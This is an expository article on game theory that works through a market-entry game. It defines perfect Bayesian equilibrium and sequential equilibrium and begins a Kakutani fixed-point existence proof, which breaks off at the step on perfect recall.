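# Existence of perfect Bayesian equilibrium in finite sequential games with incomplete information, and when level-k strategies coincide with it

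## Sequential games with hidden information

A sequential game is a mathematical model of a situation in which several parties, called players, act in turn and the result for each depends on what the others do. Market entry, bargaining and poker are examples. Each possible result has a payoff for each player, a number that is higher the more the player likes that result. When luck is involved, players compare actions by expected payoff, the average weighted by the probabilities. In many such games, some players know things that others do not, such as the cards in their hand or their own costs. A perfect Bayesian equilibrium is a standard solution for these games. It gives every player a plan and a set of beliefs. Each plan is optimal given the beliefs and the other players' plans, and the beliefs follow from the plans by the rules of probability wherever those rules apply.

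### Trees and information sets

A game tree shows who moves when. Play starts at a single point, the root, and every point where a player moves has one branch for each available action. Each path through the tree ends in a list of payoffs. The tree represents a random event as a chance move, a point whose branches have fixed probabilities. A game is finite if its tree has finitely many points.

Bonanno (2024), in *Game Theory*, gives an example with three cards, one black and two red. After a shuffle, Adele looks at the top card and tells Ben a colour, truthfully or not. Ben then guesses the real colour, winning $9 from Adele if he is right and paying her $9 if he is wrong. The game tree starts with a chance move (black with probability 1/3, red with probability 2/3), and Adele moves next, knowing the result. When Ben hears "black", he cannot tell which of two points in the tree he is at: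 the card is black and Adele told the truth, or the card is red and she lied. An information set is a group of points that the player who moves there cannot tell apart. Every point in the set must offer the same actions, since otherwise the player could use the available actions to tell the points apart. A point that the player can identify for certain is an information set on its own.

### Types

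In the card game, a shuffle produces the hidden information. Usually there is no shuffle. For example, one firm may not know another firm's costs, and it is much less obvious how to draw a tree for that. Harsanyi (1967), in *Games with Incomplete Information Played by "Bayesian" Players, I-III*, blamed the slow progress of the theory on an infinite regress. If player 1 does not know player 2's payoffs, player 1's choice depends on what player 1 expects those payoffs to be. It also depends on what player 1 thinks player 2 expects player 1's payoffs to be, on what player 1 thinks player 2 believes about player 1's expectation of player 2's payoffs, and so on.

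Harsanyi modeled incomplete information by treating everything private about a player as the player's type and assuming that a chance move at the start of the game draws every player's type. All players know the probabilities of the draw, but each learns only their own type. Ignorance about the rules of the game thus becomes ignorance about an earlier move, which information sets already represent. This turns a game of incomplete information into one of complete but imperfect information.

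The device also applies to unknowns other than costs, such as whether an opponent has a particular action available. Harsanyi treats the action as available but makes its payoff so low for some types that they would never use it. The main limitation of the construction is that it assumes a shared probability distribution over types. Two strangers' beliefs about each other may not be consistent with any single distribution, and Harsanyi dealt with that case separately. In all the games discussed below, every player knows the distribution of types.

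### The entry game

In our running example, player 1 is a firm that may enter a market, and player 2 is the firm already there. A chance move makes player 1 strong with probability 1/3 and weak with probability 2/3. Player 1 sees its type and chooses Out or In. Out ends the game. After In, player 2 sees the entry but not the type, and chooses Yield or Fight. Player 2 therefore has two decision nodes, one for each type, and both belong to the same information set.

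| Course of play | Player 1 gets | Player 2 gets |
|---|---|---|
| Out, either type | 0 | 2 |
| Strong, In, Yield | 1 | 1 |
| Strong, In, Fight | −1/2 | 0 |
| Weak, In, Yield | 1 | 0 |
| Weak, In, Fight | −2 | 1 |

Player 2 prefers to fight a weak entrant and yield to a strong one. Both types of player 1 benefit from entering if player 2 yields, but a fight hurts the weak type four times as much as the strong type.

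Three thresholds follow from the table. Let b be the probability that player 2, having seen In, assigns to "weak". Player 2 expects b from fighting and 1 − b from yielding, so player 2 fights when b is above 1/2, yields when it is below 1/2, and is indifferent when it equals 1/2. Let y be the probability that player 2 yields. A strong player 1 who enters expects y − (1 − y)/2, which is positive when y is above 1/3. A weak player 1 who enters expects y − 2(1 − y), which is positive only when y is above 2/3. For any y between 1/3 and 2/3, the strong type wants to enter and the weak type does not.

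Several textbook games have this structure. *Dynamic Games with Incomplete Information* (Rasmusen, 2005) has a family of entry games with strong and weak entrants. The closest in arithmetic is a gift-giving game in *Game Theory* (Slantchev, 2008), where a player can offer a wrapped book that is either a game theory reference the recipient wants or a Star Trek manual the recipient does not want. The recipient accepts when the probability of the wanted book is above 1/2, and the owner of that book offers it when the probability of acceptance is above 1/3.

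### Strategies and perfect recall

A strategy specifies what a player does at every information set where the player might have to move, including those the player expects never to reach. A behaviour strategy assigns a probability to every available action at each of the player's information sets. In the entry game, player 1 has two information sets, one for each type, so a behaviour strategy for player 1 consists of the probability s that the strong type enters and the probability w that the weak type enters. Player 2's behaviour strategy is the single number y.

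A player could also randomise once, before play begins, over complete plans. This is called a mixed strategy, and it takes more numbers to specify. In the entry game, Player 1 has four complete plans (both types enter, only the strong type does, only the weak type does, neither does), so three numbers are needed to fix their probabilities. The two ways of randomising are equivalent under perfect recall, which means that no player forgets what they once knew or did. Bonanno's definition of perfect recall has two parts. First, no path may pass through two points of the same information set. Second, if a player took an action on the way to one point in one of their information sets, they must have taken that same action, at the same earlier information set, on the way to every other point in it.

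Without perfect recall, a player may be unable to reproduce a mixed strategy by randomising separately at each information set. Suppose a player picks a or b, forgets the choice, and then picks c or d. By tossing one coin before play, the player can follow either "a, then c" or "b, then d", so the two choices always match. With a separate coin toss at each information set, they match only half the time, and no other pair of independent probabilities reproduces the single toss. By Kuhn's theorem, as Foo and Schipper (2025) state it, a game has perfect recall if and only if every mixed strategy has an equivalent behaviour strategy. The entry game has perfect recall because each player moves at most once in any play.

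### Beliefs from Bayes' rule

Player 2's decision turns on b, and b depends on which types enter. Bayes' rule is the formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence. Here it divides the probability of meeting a weak entrant by the probability of meeting any entrant:

b = (2/3)w / [(1/3)s + (2/3)w]

| Strong enters with probability | Weak enters with probability | Belief in "weak" after In | Player 2's best reply |
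|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2/3 | Fight |
| 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | Either |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | Yield |
| 0 | 0 | 0/0 | Depends on the belief |

When both types always enter, player 2 learns nothing from entry and keeps the original belief of 2/3. When only the strong type enters, player 2 can infer from In that the entrant is strong. In the last row, neither type enters, so Bayes' rule would require dividing by zero and doesn't determine what player 2 should believe after seeing In.

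### Nash equilibrium

A Nash equilibrium is a list of strategies, one for each player, such that no player can raise their expected payoff by changing strategy while the others keep theirs. Nash's theorem guarantees one in every finite game if players may use mixed strategies. Slantchev combines this with Kuhn's theorem to conclude that every finite game with perfect recall has a Nash equilibrium in behaviour strategies.

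The rows of the last table can be checked one at a time. If both types enter, player 2 fights, and both would have done better to stay out. If only the strong type enters, player 2 yields, and the weak type wants to come in too. Neither pattern can be an equilibrium. The second row can. If player 2 yields with probability exactly 2/3, the weak type is indifferent and may as well enter half the time, the strong type strictly prefers to enter, and player 2, with a belief of 1/2, is content to randomise. (Slantchev's gift game has an equilibrium of the same kind, and with a prior of 1/3 on the good book the owner of the bad one also offers it exactly half the time.)

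There is another Nash equilibrium, in which both types stay out and player 2 plans to fight. Player 1 gets 0, and entering would bring −1/2 or −2, depending on type. Player 2 gets 2 whatever it plans, because it never moves. Staying out is also an equilibrium outcome if player 2 plans to yield with any probability up to 1/3, since even the strong type still gains nothing by entering.

Nash equilibrium is too weak here. A player's expected payoff weights the outcome at each information set by the probability of reaching it. A bad choice at an information set reached with positive probability lowers the player's overall payoff, so the Nash condition rules it out. If the information set is off-path, meaning that the strategies reach it with probability zero, the choice there does not affect the player's payoff and the condition allows any choice. In the equilibrium without entry, player 2's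 only information set is off-path, so the definition does not require that player 2 would want to carry out the threat to fight. The threat is reasonable if player 2 would believe a surprise entrant to be weak with probability above 1/2, but it is a bluff if player 2 would believe the entrant to be strong. Nash equilibrium cannot distinguish the two cases because it does not include beliefs.

The bluff is clearer if player 2 gets −1, instead of 1, from fighting a weak entrant. The expected payoff is then −b from fighting and 1 − b from yielding, so yielding is better by 1 whatever player 2 believes. Yet it is still a Nash equilibrium for both types to stay out and player 2 to plan to fight.

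### Why subgame perfection does not help

Game theorists already had a remedy for empty threats in games without hidden information. Subgame-perfect equilibrium requires a Nash equilibrium in every subgame as well as in the whole game. Slantchev presents an example that goes back to a 1965 article by Reinhard Selten. Player 1 can end the game at once, with a payoff of 2 for each player, or pass the move to player 2, who chooses between payoffs of 3 for player 1 and 1 for player 2, and payoffs of 0 for both. In one Nash equilibrium, player 1 ends the game because player 2 threatens to choose 0 for both. But if player 2 actually had to move, they would rather have 1 than 0. Player 2's decision is a subgame by itself, so subgame perfection rules out the equilibrium that relies on this threat.

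A subgame is a part of the tree that could be a game of its own. In Bonanno's definition, it must start at a point that forms an information set by itself, and it must contain the whole of any information set it touches. The entry game's only subgame is the entire game. Neither of player 2's two points can start a subgame, because they share an information set. Player 1's decision as a strong type forms an information set by itself, but the part of the tree that follows it includes only one of player 2's points, and the same is true for the weak type. Bonanno notes that in any game whose only subgame is itself, the subgame-perfect equilibria are the Nash equilibria. Changing the one payoff does not alter the shape of the tree, so even the threat that is bad at every belief survives. Rasmusen finds the same in a version where fighting brings the incumbent 0 or 1 and colluding brings 50, and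 says the implausible equilibrium "escapes elimination by a technicality".

In *Reexamination of the Perfectness Concept for Equilibrium Points in Extensive Games* (1975), Selten wrote that the earlier definition did not remove every difficulty with unreached parts of a game and that his first use of the word "perfect" had been premature.

### A test at every information set

The stronger test applies at every information set, whether or not it begins a subgame. Whether Fight is a good choice after In depends on player 2's belief about the entrant, which Bayes' rule cannot determine off the path. The standard response, as Milchtaich describes it, is to make beliefs part of the solution. An assessment combines a behaviour strategy for every player with a belief at every information set. Kreps and Wilson (1982), in *Sequential Equilibria*, required assessments to satisfy sequential rationality,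 which means that every decision is part of an optimal strategy for the rest of the game, both on and off the path. In the changed entry game, this requirement immediately eliminates the threat to fight. In the original game, whether the threat survives depends on player 2's belief, and the versions of perfect Bayesian equilibrium differ in which beliefs they allow there.

Such an assessment does not obviously exist in every game. Its strategies must be optimal given its beliefs, and its beliefs come from its strategies, so neither can be settled first. Nash's theorem guarantees an equilibrium, but that equilibrium may rest on empty threats. The main question is whether every finite sequential game with perfect recall has at least one assessment that passes the stronger test. A further question is whether players could reach one by reasoning in steps. In level-k reasoning, for instance, a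 player starts from a simple guess about how others behave, works out the best response to it, then the best response to that, and stops after a few rounds. Such a player never has to solve for strategies and beliefs together, and the resulting strategies may not form an equilibrium.

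## What a perfect Bayesian equilibrium requires of beliefs

Economists use "perfect Bayesian equilibrium" (PBE) for several different definitions. All require sequential rationality and beliefs that follow Bayes' rule at information sets the strategies reach. They differ over what a player may believe at off-path information sets. The weakest version allows any belief there, while the strictest, Kreps and Wilson's sequential equilibrium, allows only beliefs that small, independent mistakes could have produced.

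### Sequential rationality as a formula

An assessment is a pair (σ, μ), where σ is the players' strategies and μ(x) is the probability that the player to move assigns to being at point x. The values of μ add up to 1 within each information set. In the entry game, the only belief that matters is b, since each of player 1's information sets has a single point.

Take an information set h and the player who moves there. Let V(x; σ) be the payoff this player can expect if play starts from point x and everyone follows σ. The condition for sequential rationality at h, as Merotto and Wolitzky (2026), in *Conditional Probability Perfect Bayesian Equilibrium*, state it, is

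Σ μ(x) · V(x; σ) ≥ Σ μ(x) · V(x; σ′)

Both sums run over the points x in h, and the inequality must hold for every σ′ that differs from σ only in this player's strategy. An assessment is sequentially rational if this condition holds at every information set. For player 2 in the entry game, the condition requires y to be a best choice when Fight gives a payoff of b and Yield gives 1 − b.

The beliefs in this formula concern only the past. From x onward, the other players follow σ, even if someone had to depart from σ for play to reach x. A player who has seen a deviation therefore expects no further deviations, an assumption that later drew criticism.

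The alternative σ′ may change the player's action at h and at later information sets. Testing one action at a time is easier. Watson (2023), in *Partially Constructed Sequential Equilibrium (Note)*, points out that this shortcut is valid for sequential equilibrium, because each player in such an equilibrium updates properly from one of their information sets to the next.

### The weakest version, and the entry game solved

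Weak PBE adds one requirement to sequential rationality. Let P(x) and P(h) be the probabilities of reaching the point x and the information set h under σ. If P(h) is positive, then μ(x) = P(x)/P(h). If P(h) is zero, the player may hold any belief about which point in h has been reached.

The thresholds from the first section are enough to find every weak PBE of the entry game. The strong type wants to enter when y is above 1/3, and the weak type when y is above 2/3. Player 2 fights when b is above 1/2 and yields when b is below 1/2.

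| Probability y that player 2 yields | Player 1's best reply | Belief b after In | Is y optimal given b? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1/3 | Neither type enters | Free | Yes, if b is at least 1/2 (for y = 0) or exactly 1/2 (for y above 0) |
| Exactly 1/3 | Weak stays out, strong is indifferent | 0 if strong ever enters, otherwise free | Only if strong stays out and b = 1/2 |
| Between 1/3 and 2/3 | Only strong enters | 0 | No, player 2 would always yield |
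| Exactly 2/3 | Strong enters, weak is indifferent | 2w/(1 + 2w) | Only if w = 1/2, which makes b = 1/2 |
| Above 2/3 | Both types enter | 2/3 | No, player 2 would always fight |

So the only equilibria are the two kinds found earlier. In one kind, a family, nobody enters and y is at most 1/3. In the other, there is entry, and s is 1, w is 1/2 and y is 2/3. Within the family, b can be anything from 1/2 to 1 if player 2 plans to fight for certain, but it must be exactly 1/2 if player 2 plans to yield sometimes, since player 2 randomises only when indifferent. In the equilibrium with entry, the expected payoffs are 1/2 for the strong type, 0 for the weak type and 1 for player 2, who gets 2 when nobody enters.

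Adding beliefs eliminates none of the Nash equilibria here, but it shows what player 2 must believe about an unexpected entrant for the threat to be credible. If the game is changed so that player 2 gets −1 from fighting a weak entrant, the only equilibrium has both types entering and player 2 yielding.

Many different beliefs often support the same equilibrium outcome. Manea (2010), in *14.126 Game Theory*, describes a game in which player 1 is surly with probability 0.9 and wimpy with probability 0.1 and orders beer or quiche, and player 2 then decides whether to fight. The game has two equilibrium outcomes, one in which both types order beer and one in which both order quiche. In each, player 2 may assign any probability of at least 1/2 to player 1 being wimpy if player 1 orders the other breakfast.

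### Bayes' rule after a surprise

Weak PBE allows some beliefs that contradict the strategies. Bonanno (2010) gives a three-player example in *AGM-consistency and perfect Bayesian equilibrium. Part I*. Player 1 chooses a, b or c, and c ends the game. After b, player 2 chooses d or e. Player 3 moves last, choosing f or g, and knows only that player 1 did not choose c. For player 3, f is better than g only if player 1 chose b and player 2 chose e.

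Suppose players 1, 2 and 3 play c, d and f. Given f, player 1 gets 1 from c and would get 0 from a or b, and player 2 prefers d to e. Player 3's choice of f is optimal if player 3, when called on to move, is sure that b and e were played. But player 2's strategy is d, so even if player 1 unexpectedly chose b, player 3 should expect d to have followed. The assessment is still a weak PBE because player 3's information set is off-path. The strategies are also subgame-perfect, since the only subgame is the whole game. If action a is removed, player 2's move begins a subgame in which f is not a best reply to d. The assessment is then still a weak PBE, but the strategies are no longer subgame-perfect.

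Textbooks often deal with this by asking for Bayes' rule "whenever possible". González-Díaz and Meléndez-Jiménez (2010), in *On the Notion of Perfect Bayesian Equilibrium*, argue that it is sometimes unclear what that means. Bonanno makes it precise with a plausibility order, a ranking of all histories (sequences of moves so far) in which ties are possible. The order must satisfy three conditions:

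- Adding an action to a history leaves its plausibility unchanged if the strategies give the action positive probability, and lowers it otherwise.
- At each information set, the player gives positive probability to the most plausible histories there and to no others.
- Among equally plausible histories, probabilities follow Bayes' rule.

In the example, b followed by d is as plausible as b alone, and b followed by e is less plausible. Player 3 therefore cannot believe that e was played, and f is no longer optimal. Player 3 can still consider either a or b the more likely deviation by player 1. The approach comes from a theory of belief revision by Alchourrón, Gärdenfors and Makinson (the AGM of the title). Konicki, Chakraborty and Wellman (2026) use Bonanno's definition in an algorithm that computes equilibria of two-player games.

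### No signalling what you don't know

Bonanno's ranking of deviations allows players to treat a deviation as evidence of something the deviating player never knew. Take the entry game's equilibrium with entry, where b is 1/2, and add a supplier that moves at the same time as player 1 and does not know player 1's type. Everyone expects the supplier to keep its price, but the supplier raises it. A plausibility order may rank "weak, In, price rise" as more plausible than "strong, In, price rise". The price rise would then make player 2 certain that the entrant is weak.

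Fudenberg and Tirole (1991), in *Perfect Bayesian Equilibrium and Sequential Equilibrium*, rule this out. Their main definition is for finite multi-stage games with observed actions and independent types, where chance draws each player's type separately and everyone sees all the actions after each stage. Beliefs about a player's type may change only in response to that player's own actions, and beliefs about different players' types stay independent. Bayes' rule applies from each stage to the next, even after an earlier action that had zero probability, as long as the strategies give the latest actions positive probability. All the other players share the same belief about any given player's type.

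Under these conditions, b stays at 1/2 after the supplier raises its price. If the surprise is In, player 2 may still believe anything about the entrant, since player 1 does know its own type. Fudenberg and Tirole also give a version for general finite games. Roughly, if a player cannot tell two points apart and takes the same action at both, that action must not change the points' relative probability.

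Many applications do not have the multi-stage structure. Watson (2025), in *Perfect Bayesian Equilibrium*, gives an example in which a state is 0 or 1 with equal probability and player 1, without seeing it, chooses an experiment that gives evidence about it. Player 2 sees the experiment and its result, then chooses action 0 or action 1. Player 2 gets 0 from action 0, and gets 1 from action 1 in state 1 and −2 in state 0. Player 1 always wants player 2 to choose action 1. The best experiment for player 1 always gives the result "1" in state 1 and gives it half the time in state 0. After a result of "1", the probability of state 1 is 2/3, which is just enough for player 2 to be willing to choose action 1. The experiment gives this result three-quarters of the time.

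In one weak PBE, player 1 instead chooses an experiment that reveals the state exactly, and gets action 1 only half the time. Player 1 does not switch to the better experiment because player 2 would take a report of "1" from it as proof of state 0. But player 1 did not know the state, so the switch cannot be evidence about it. Watson notes that Bonanno's definition does not exclude such beliefs either.

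Watson's own condition, plain consistency, does exclude them. It represents a player's belief as a probability distribution over everyone's complete strategies, including the draws made by chance. Suppose the player regards one part of the distribution (here, the state) as independent of another (player 1's choice of experiment), and then learns something separate about each. The player must update the two parts separately, using Bayes' rule for each part wherever it applies, even if what the player learned about the other part was a complete surprise. Player 2 may therefore revise any opinion about player 1's strategy, but must assign probability 2/3 to state 1 after the report.

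### Sequential equilibrium

A fully mixed strategy gives every action positive probability. If all players use such strategies, play reaches every information set with positive probability, and Bayes' rule determines every belief. Kreps and Wilson call an assessment (σ, μ) consistent if some sequence of fully mixed strategies σ¹, σ², … converges to σ and the beliefs μ¹, μ², … that Bayes' rule derives from them converge to μ. A sequential equilibrium is an assessment that is both consistent and sequentially rational. The small probabilities that vanish in the limit are often called trembles, and they can be read as mistakes that players make independently at different information sets.

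Deriving beliefs from trembles excludes some beliefs that Watson's plain consistency allows. In an example by Merotto and Wolitzky, A's strategy is to end the game, but A instead moves left or right. B then takes one of two actions with equal probability, whichever way A moved. C sees B's action but not A's. Under plain consistency, C may conclude that A went left after one of B's actions and right after the other, because plain consistency compares only consecutive information sets of the same player, and C's two information sets never occur in the same play. With trembles, A's mistakes to the left and to the right have some fixed ratio at each step of the sequence, and C learns nothing about A's move from B's action. C must therefore hold the same belief after either action.

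In the entry game, every weak PBE is also a sequential equilibrium. When neither type means to enter, suppose the strong type enters by mistake with probability 1/m and the weak type with probability c/m. Bayes' rule then gives b = 2c/(1 + 2c) for every m. This is 1/2 when c = 1/2 and 2/3 when c = 1, and it approaches 1 as c grows. The limiting belief is exactly b = 1 if the strong type's mistakes have probability 1/m² and the weak type's 1/m. In the equilibrium with entry, player 2's information set is on the path, so Bayes' rule fixes b.

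### The dispute over limits

Kreps and Wilson conceded that consistency is not wholly intuitive, but defended it by claiming that each consistent off-path belief fits some single alternative theory of how the opponents are playing. Kreps and Ramey (1987), in *Structural Consistency, Consistency, and Sequential Rationality*, showed by example that this claim is false. They also found that even where such a theory exists, it can contradict the assumption of no further deviations.

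Milchtaich (2023) shows the conflict in *Agnostic Sequential Rationality* by retelling one of their own examples. Chance decides whether three players move in the order 1, 2, 3 or 3, 2, 1, and none of them knows which. Players 1 and 3 can each quit or proceed, and player 2 chooses among three actions, L, R and P. In every Nash equilibrium, players 1 and 3 both quit, so player 2 never gets to move. They quit because player 2 would play L and R with probability at most 1/3 each. This plan, which may simply be to play P, is optimal only if player 2 thinks that either of the others might have moved first and proceeded. Any single theory that produces this belief must have both players proceeding with positive probability. But one of them moves after player 2, and under sequential rationality that player is still assumed to quit.

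Kreps and Ramey avoided this problem by combining two theories, so that a player believes either player 1 or player 3 deviated, but not both. Such combinations can account for the beliefs in every sequential equilibrium, but they also correlate the opponents' deviations. Kreps and Ramey pointed out that other correlations, which consistency forbids, might then seem just as reasonable. They concluded that "no single alternate notion" of consistent beliefs seemed ideal.

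Merotto and Wolitzky argue for allowing correlated trembles. In their example, three firms choose whether to invest. A firm that invests earns the number of investing firms minus 3/2, and a firm that stays out earns nothing. A and B decide simultaneously, and C decides after seeing only B's choice. In equilibrium all three invest. If B unexpectedly stays out, sequential equilibrium requires C to remain certain that A invested, so C invests and expects to earn 1/2. Yet C might well suspect that some shock has hit both A and B, and if A stayed out too, C would lose 1/2 by investing. Merotto and Wolitzky's version of PBE keeps the limit construction but lets the trembles be correlated, so C may hold either belief. The example is a strong case against requiring independence where a common cause is likely, but it gives no reason to drop the requirement when players act in isolation.

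Another objection is that players need not share an explanation for something that was never supposed to happen. Manea replies that equilibrium analysis already assumes players agree about each other's strategies, so assuming they agree after a surprise is in the same spirit. Manea also prefers sequential equilibrium because PBE has no single clear definition. Bonanno (2015) objects that the limit condition is hard to check and interpret. *AGM-consistency and perfect Bayesian equilibrium. Part II* (Bonanno, 2014) avoids limits by adding conditions to the plausibility order that turn a PBE into a sequential equilibrium.

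Milchtaich raises a more basic objection, that an equilibrium should not depend on choosing one of several equally reasonable off-path beliefs. An agnostic sequential equilibrium must be sequentially rational for every consistent belief. In the entry game, this requirement eliminates the whole family of equilibria without entry, because player 2 could just as consistently believe that a surprise entrant is strong. The equilibrium with entry meets this requirement, but some finite games have no agnostic sequential equilibrium.

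### Why one existence proof is enough

Every sequential equilibrium is a weak PBE. If σ reaches h with positive probability, the beliefs along the sequence are ratios whose denominators do not shrink to zero, so they converge to P(x)/P(h), as Bayes' rule requires. Proving the same result for the other definitions of PBE takes longer arguments.

| Definition | Class of games for which the inclusion holds | Source of the result |
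|---|---|---|
| Weak PBE | Finite, perfect recall | Directly from the definitions |
| Fudenberg and Tirole, main version | Finite multi-stage, observed actions, independent types | Stated by Manea and Watson |
| Fudenberg and Tirole, general version | Finite, perfect recall | A 1996 article by Pierpaolo Battigalli, according to Merotto and Wolitzky |
| Bonanno | Finite, perfect recall | Bonanno |
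| Watson | Finite, perfect recall | Watson |
| Merotto and Wolitzky | Finite, perfect recall | Merotto and Wolitzky |

The definitions of PBE that lie between weak PBE and sequential equilibrium cannot all be ranked by strength. Merotto and Wolitzky show, for instance, that neither their definition nor Watson's implies the other, even when players may hold different beliefs. In the entry game, weak PBE and sequential equilibrium coincide, so every intermediate definition that applies gives the same equilibria.

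The inclusions also mean that a game with a sequential equilibrium has a PBE in each of these senses. The main objection to consistency, that it excludes too many beliefs, therefore does not affect an existence proof. The proof can show that a sequential equilibrium exists by starting from strategies that give every action at least a small probability and then letting that minimum shrink to zero.

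## Equilibrium when every action must have a minimum probability

Existence proofs in game theory usually rely on a fixed-point theorem. A fixed point of a rule is a point that the rule sends to itself. For Nash equilibrium, the rule takes a list of strategies and returns every player's best replies to it, so a fixed point is a list in which every player already plays a best reply. For a PBE, the rule must also cover beliefs. It takes an assessment and returns the strategies that are optimal given its beliefs, together with the beliefs that Bayes' rule derives from its strategies. Ouyang, Tavafoghi and Teneketzis (2015), in *Dynamic Games with Asymmetric Information*, identify this circular dependence as the reason PBE are hard to compute. One can work out the beliefs before the strategies only in games where actions reveal nothing that matters to the other players.

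### Beliefs jump at probability zero

Roughly speaking, a fixed-point theorem needs a rule whose output does not jump when the input changes slightly. Bayes' rule can jump near any strategies that leave an information set with probability zero. In the entry game, the belief in "weak" after In simplifies to b = 2w/(s + 2w), where s and w are the probabilities that the strong and weak types enter. If s = 0.001 and w = 0, then b is 0. If s = 0 and w = 0.001, then b is 1. If both are 0.001, then b is 2/3. All three cases are very close to the one where neither type enters, and replacing 0.001 with a smaller number brings them closer without changing b. When neither type enters, the formula gives 0/0, and no choice of b there would agree with all the neighbouring values.

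This is easy to overlook. Etessami (2014), in *The complexity of computing a (quasi-)perfect equilibrium*, reports an error in a proof sketch by Daskalakis, Fabrikant and Papadimitriou. They had assumed that any behaviour strategies determine a probability distribution over the points of every information set, and later sent Etessami a correction.

One could instead let the rule return every possible belief at an information set with probability zero, as weak PBE does. The jump then disappears and a fixed point exists, but it may not even be a Nash equilibrium. Suppose another player secretly picks A or B, and that player's strategy is to pick A. You can stop, for a payoff of 1, or go on and choose L or R. L pays 3 after A and 0 after B, while R pays 0 after A and 3 after B. Consider the plan to stop, and to choose R if you do go on. The second information set is off-path, so the rule allows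 you to be certain of B there, which makes R optimal. At the first information set you are certain of A, so going on and then choosing R would pay 0, and stopping is optimal too. Neither action can be improved by changing it alone, but the plan is not a Nash equilibrium, because changing both to go on and choose L would pay 3.

### A minimum for every action

Requiring every action to have a minimum probability ensures that every information set is reached with positive probability. For a whole number m, a 1/m-bounded strategy is a behaviour strategy that assigns every available action a probability of at least 1/m. The perturbed game is the original game with only these strategies allowed. The number m must be at least the largest number of actions at any information set, since otherwise the minimum probabilities there would add up to more than 1. If m equals the number of actions at an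 information set, the player must play them all with equal probability, while a larger m allows the probabilities to differ.

Selten's *Reexamination of the Perfectness Concept for Equilibrium Points in Extensive Games* introduced minimum probabilities to define perfect equilibrium, and proved that every finite game with perfect recall has such an equilibrium. These minimum probabilities are Selten's trembles, and they may differ between actions. *Smoothing Method for Approximate Extensive-Form Perfect Equilibrium* (2017) first allows a separate minimum for each action at each information set, then uses a single minimum for all of them, as 1/m-bounded strategies do. Requiring a minimum probability for every action depends on the number of actions being finite. For example, *A general definition of perfect equilibrium* (2025) points out that a player who chooses from all the numbers between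 0 and 1 cannot give each of them positive probability.

With a minimum in place, Bayes' rule applies everywhere. If the path to a point x includes d moves by players, then

P(x) ≥ c · (1/m)^d

where c is the product of the probabilities of the chance moves on the path. This is positive as long as the tree has no chance branches of probability zero, and one can simply delete any that it has. So every information set h has positive probability, and the belief at each of its points is μ(x) = P(x)/P(h).

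These beliefs are also continuous in the strategies, because P(x) is a product of probabilities, P(h) is a sum of such products, and a ratio of continuous functions is continuous wherever the denominator is not zero. Cao and Dang (2025) note in *A Characterization of Sequential Equilibrium through ε-Perfect γ-Sequential Equilibrium* that this continuity holds for all fully mixed strategies. Fixed-point theorems require a set that contains all its own limits, and the strategies that give every action a probability of at least 1/m form such a set. Requiring only that every probability be positive would not be enough, because a sequence of positive probabilities such as 1/2, 1/3, 1/4, … converges to 0.

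In the entry game with m = 10, both s and w lie between 0.1 and 0.9. The belief b is smallest when the strong type enters as often as possible and the weak type as rarely as possible, which gives 0.2/1.1, or about 0.18. It is largest in the opposite case, which gives 1.8/1.9, or about 0.95. Player 2 can therefore never be certain of the entrant's type.

### One agent for each information set

Players who move more than once cause a separate difficulty, because the probabilities they choose at different information sets multiply. In the stopping example, suppose L gives a payoff of 1 instead of 3, and you know that the other player picked A. Stopping while planning R is then a best reply, with a payoff of 1, and so is going on and choosing L. The strategy halfway between these two is to go on with probability 1/2 and choose L with probability 1/2. Its payoff is only 3/4, because a quarter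 of the time you go on and choose R. The set of best replies is therefore not convex, and the theorem used below requires it to be.

Selten's agent normal form avoids the problem. It assigns each information set to a separate agent, and *Observable Perfect Equilibrium* (2022) describes these agents as sharing the original player's payoff. The agents in the entry game are the strong type, the weak type and player 2. Each agent chooses probabilities at only one information set, so no two probabilities it chooses are multiplied together.

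Manea gives another reason for using agents, which is that separate agents tremble independently. If the minimums applied to complete plans instead of single actions, a player's trembles at different information sets could be correlated. A player who trembles at the first move might be much more likely to tremble at the second, and trembles like that can support an equilibrium that is not subgame-perfect.

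### Kakutani's theorem

Shizuo Kakutani proved the theorem in 1941. It concerns a set S and a rule F that assigns to each point σ of S a subset F(σ) of S, such as a set of best replies. Suppose that:

- S is non-empty, compact (it is bounded and contains all its limits) and convex (it contains the whole line segment between any two of its points).
- F(σ) is non-empty and convex for every σ in S.
- F has a closed graph. That is, if σ¹, σ², … converges to σ, if p¹, p², … converges to p, and if each pⁿ belongs to F(σⁿ), then p belongs to F(σ).

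Then there is a point σ* in S that belongs to F(σ*).

The agent at information set h chooses a list of probabilities p(a), one for each action a, that add up to 1 and are all at least 1/m. The set of such lists is non-empty if m is at least the number of actions, because it then contains the list with equal probabilities. It is bounded, since no probability exceeds 1, and closed, since a limit of numbers that are at least 1/m is also at least 1/m. It is convex, since any weighted average of two such lists is another such list. Let S be the set of all combinations of one list per agent. S has the same properties.

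Now hold the other agents' strategies fixed. The agent's expected payoff is

U(p) = C + Σ p(a) · Q(a)

Here C is the contribution of the paths that miss h. Q(a) is the contribution of the paths that pass through h and take action a there, leaving out the factor p(a) itself. Perfect recall ensures that no path passes through h twice, so p appears in neither C nor Q, and U is linear in p. For player 2 in the entry game,

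U = C + y · (s/3) + (1 − y) · (2w/3)

since yielding pays 1 against a strong entrant and fighting pays 1 against a weak one.

A continuous function on a compact set has a maximum, so the agent has at least one best reply. A best reply gives probability 1/m to every action whose Q is below the highest and divides the rest among the actions with the highest Q, with at least 1/m for each. Because U is linear, every weighted average of two best replies is also a best reply, so the set of best replies is convex.

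To show that the best-reply correspondence has a closed graph, let σⁿ converge to σ, and let pⁿ be a best reply to σⁿ that converges to p. For any allowed list q, the payoff from pⁿ against σⁿ is at least the payoff from q against σⁿ. Both payoffs are continuous because they are sums of products of probabilities, so the inequality still holds in the limit. Therefore p does at least as well against σ as any allowed q, so p is a best reply to σ.

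Player 2's choice shows why the theorem must allow sets of best replies, not only single ones. As b rises through 1/2, the best y drops from 1 − 1/m to 1/m, so a rule that returned a single number would have to jump there. When b is exactly 1/2, every y from 1/m to 1 − 1/m is a best reply, and this interval connects the two values.

Let F(σ) be the set of all combinations of one best reply to σ per agent. F satisfies Kakutani's conditions, so some σ* belongs to F(σ*), which means that each agent's strategy in σ* is a best reply to the others' strategies.

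### What perfect recall does

The theorem gives an equilibrium among agents. The proof requires an equilibrium among the original players, in which each player acts optimally given their beliefs, and this follows from the agents' equilibrium because the players have perfect recall.

Take a player's information set h and split the probability of reaching each point x in it into two factors, one for the player's own earlier actions and one for everything else:

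P(x) = own(x) · rest(x)

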